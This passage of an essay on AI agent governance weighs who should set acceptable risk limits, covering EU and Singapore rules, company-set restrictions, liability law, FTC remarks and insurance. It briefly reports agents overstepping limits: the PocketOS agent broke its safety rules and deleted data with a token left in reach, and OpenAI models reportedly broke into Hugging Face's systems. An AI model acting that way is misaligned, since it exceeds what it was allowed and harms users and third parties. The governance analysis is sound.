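Gardhouse and colleagues think agents widen a knowledge gap that the Act already had to deal with. The company that makes the model knows most about its weaknesses and the deployer knows most about where it will be used, so neither can judge the risk alone.

Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month, and it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost. Results at Anthropic's offices improved a lot when the company repeated the experiment with newer models and better oversight tools. But at the headquarters of The Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anyone who had judged the risk from the improved results at Anthropic would have badly underestimated it at the newspaper.

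The Act requires the provider to judge residual risk. Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system, and report problems. With agents, however, the deployer often makes the decision that matters most, as PocketOS did when it left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that risk management has to continue after deployment, because a model's maker can't foresee every combination of tools and permissions. They also doubt that rules that rely on the provider to disclose information will work when several companies share responsibility.

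The Act sets separate duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. A company that follows the code must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, using a safety margin for uncertainty and risk tiers linked to the model's capabilities. If the risks are unacceptable, it must restrict the model or hold it back. The code also calls for testing the model as an agent, with tools and a goal to pursue over time. Every company must assess at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An everyday agent's mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice, are far smaller in scale, so they can fall outside both parts of the Act.

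Singapore's government has published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It advises organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, considering factors such as an agent's access to sensitive data and whether its actions can be reversed, and to decide which steps need a person's approval. This advice is sensible and would have helped PocketOS. But the framework is voluntary, and neither it nor the EU's code sets a maximum probability of harm.

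### Limits that companies set for themselves

Most of the limits on everyday agents come from the companies that make and use them. Users can change some of these limits, such as the default Anthropic introduced for Claude Code in August 2026, but others are fixed. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the agent to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. Users also had to watch while the agent did certain tasks, such as sending email. OpenAI was deciding which risks were acceptable, although it expressed the decision as a list of actions instead of a probability.

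*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how several parties' decisions can combine to cause harm. An agent might send a customer's private details to a stranger because the user asked for a reply, the deployer had connected the agent to customer records, and the developer had let it send email without asking for approval. Changing any one of these decisions might have prevented the harm.

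A written prohibition is also weaker than a technical one. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke its safety rules but never exceeded the access it had. A rule against deletion depends on the agent obeying it, whereas a token without permission to delete prevents deletion even if the agent disobeys.

### Paying afterwards

Liability can partly substitute for a limit on the chance of harm. The law makes someone pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to be careful. Suppose a provider could prevent 5,000 billing errors a year, worth $100 each, with a safeguard that costs $300,000. If it has to pay for every error, the safeguard saves it $500,000 in compensation, for a net gain of $200,000. This incentive doesn't require a regulator to know the error rate or choose an acceptable one.

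This works poorly when losses are small and scattered. Many customers won't notice an extra $100 on a bill, and few of those who do will hire a lawyer. If only one in 20 claims the money back, the safeguard saves the provider $25,000 in compensation, so it isn't worth buying. A group lawsuit or a government agency can restore some of the pressure on the provider by combining the claims, if someone discovers the pattern.

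It also works poorly when nobody can prove fault. In a negligence case, the injured person must usually show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A renter who lost a day's holiday because of the PocketOS deletion could blame the rental firm, PocketOS, Cursor's maker, Anthropic or Railway, and each could blame the others. The renter has none of their records, and the claim is too small to justify suing five companies.

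Some laws make proof easier by holding the maker of a defective product liable even if it was careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which gave member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law, treats software as a product. People can claim for destroyed data unless they used it professionally, but companies can't claim at all. A family that lost its photographs to a defective agent might therefore have a case, but a company like PocketOS wouldn't.

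A third problem is that some defendants can't pay. Suppose an accountant has $50,000 and uses an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of exposing files, which would cost her clients $500,000. The expected harm is $500 a year, but she can't lose more than she has, so her own expected loss is only $50. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 a year would prevent more expected harm than it cost, but she would save money by going without it. Even when a defendant can pay in full, compensation has the weaknesses Nozick described.

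### User or provider?

The question of liability became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Soon afterwards, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure of the answer.

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects American courts to apply several existing bodies of law. Under agency law, a court would ask whether the person or firm that deployed the agent had authorised its actions. Under product liability and negligence law, it would ask whether the provider had designed the agent badly or failed to warn users of its limits. A contract between the deployer and the provider can divide the cost, but it doesn't bind a customer who never signed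 it.

A case against Workday, which makes software for managing staff, shows that a provider can't assume its customers will take all the blame. People who said Workday's screening tool had discriminated against them sued the company directly. The court let the claims go ahead on the theory that the tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it, but that decision didn't settle who was liable.

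Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't decide which of them is liable. If the small firm's assistant sends a customer's bank details to a stranger, the provider can still argue that the firm gave the assistant too much access, and the firm can still argue that the provider built it badly.

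### "What do we do about the tool?"

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, takes a similar view. He spoke about agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes him on a tool that follows an instruction: "I don't think we would say, 'Oh, what do we do about the tool?'" Ferguson objected to describing agents as people, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid responsibility. According to Brinsa, he also said that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told.

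That isn't true of every case, since the PocketOS agent broke its instructions. But Ferguson's main point holds, because people chose the agent's tools and left the token within its reach. A company can be responsible for giving an agent the power to do something, even if it didn't foresee that the agent would do it.

Calling an agent a tool doesn't settle who is responsible for its mistakes. If the owner of the small firm tells the assistant to pay the plumber and it pays twice, the comparison could make the owner responsible for using the tool or the provider responsible for making it. The comparison can even protect a provider, as it did in the Perplexity case, where the appeals court treated the shopper as the one using the Assistant to enter Amazon. Ferguson's record suggests that he wouldn't blame providers for everything. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, an AI writing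 service that could produce fake reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson believes the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it illegally.

Human-like language may not change whom people blame. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people articles about AI written with or without such language. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. The wording made little or no difference. A separate group of 97 who read warnings about AI's dangers did change their views of AI, so reading could affect opinions. But the main articles were neutral explanations, not statements from a company under investigation, and participants read them only once. Ferguson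 may be right that companies use this language to deflect blame, even if it doesn't work very well.

Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, and he doesn't want new laws yet. *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that he told a Senate committee in April that the FTC shouldn't become the "general all-purpose AI regulator". But the FTC is using the powers it has. *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed on 30 September an investigation of those two companies and others.

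Hacking law fits agents less well than consumer law does. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who pointed out that the main federal hacking statute applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a company's systems and no person meant it to, the victim may struggle to show that anyone broke that law.

### What insurers will cover

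Insurance could fix the accountant's weak incentive. If the law required her to insure against the full $500,000, a fair premium would be $500 a year before the insurer's own costs. If the insurer dropped that charge for accountants with the $200 safeguard, she would have a good reason to buy the safeguard. The clients would also get their money if something went wrong.

However, the insurer would need to know the risk, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, says there are few past claims to estimate it from. Suppose an insurer had covered 1,000 accountants for a year without a claim. By the rule of three, each accountant's yearly chance of a claim could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, so the fair premium could be anything up to $1,500. The accountants would probably be using a different model by the time the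 insurer had better data.

Shared faults are a bigger worry. If 1,000 accountants each pay $500 and their agents fail independently, the insurer collects $500,000 a year and expects one $500,000 claim. If all the agents share a model and fail together, the insurer will probably go centuries without a claim, then owe $500 million in a single year. An executive at Verisk, which supplies insurers with data and policy wording, told Reuters that such events are one reason some insurers are discussing exclusions.

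Most insurers in the Reuters report were clarifying their cyber policies without excluding AI. QBE, for example, still covers an ordinary cyber incident that AI helped to cause. The difficult cases involve an agent that does damage with access its owner deliberately gave it, because many policies are written for a break-in or some other security event. An agent asked to fix weaknesses in a company's network might exploit one and expose private data, with no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for some AI failures, such as a model that performs badly.

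Other kinds of policy are starting to cover less. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in August that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, and that most clients hadn't checked theirs. These are the policies most likely to pay people harmed by a business. A firm may believe its insurer will compensate customers for the assistant's mistakes, and learn about the exclusion only when it makes a claim.

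### Who should set the limit?

Companies have some advantages in setting limits. A provider can see millions of actions in its records and change a default within days, as Railway did when it added its delay to deletions after the PocketOS incident. The EU, by contrast, postponed Article 9 by more than a year because the supporting standards weren't ready. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that governments struggle to afford the technical expertise needed to oversee agents. A regulator that set one error rate for every assistant today would be guessing, and a bad guess could block useful agents or approve dangerous ones.

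But knowing more about a risk doesn't give a company the right to impose it on others. A provider earns money from agents that work quickly and seldom stop to ask, and the people its agents harm may not be its customers. Competition can make this worse. Suppose one provider charges a firm $5 a month more than its rival does, for an assistant that makes half as many mistakes with the data of the firm's customers. The firm pays the $5 but its customers get most of the benefit, so the firm may choose the cheaper assistant. A legal limit that applied to both providers would protect the careful one from losing business for that reason.

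Voluntary promises can help a little. Top AI developers made safety commitments at the White House in the week after Ferguson's speech, and Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could act against a company that broke them. But the possibility of FTC action gives companies a reason to promise only what they are sure to keep. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, calls big tech's attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), and wants Congress to help regulate AI.

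Regulators have a stronger claim to decide for third parties. They answer to elected governments, people can challenge their decisions in court, and they can hear from the accountant's clients as well as the accountant. But they can also rely too much on industry. Ferguson warns against listening only to the largest companies about how to regulate them, and Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's role in writing the EU's standards could weaken the rules for agents. A regulator that simply adopted the industry's preferred limit would have the authority to set it but would add little judgement of its own.

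The decision can be divided. The firm's owner can choose how much of the firm's own money to risk, and the provider can decide whether to meet a limit with a delay, a token with narrower permissions or an automated check. Neither has a good claim to decide alone how often the firm's customers may lose money. A regulator without enough evidence to set that figure could start by requiring providers and deployers to report serious errors and the number of actions their agents took. The best argument for leaving the decision to companies is that they know more than the regulator, and these reports would reduce that advantage.
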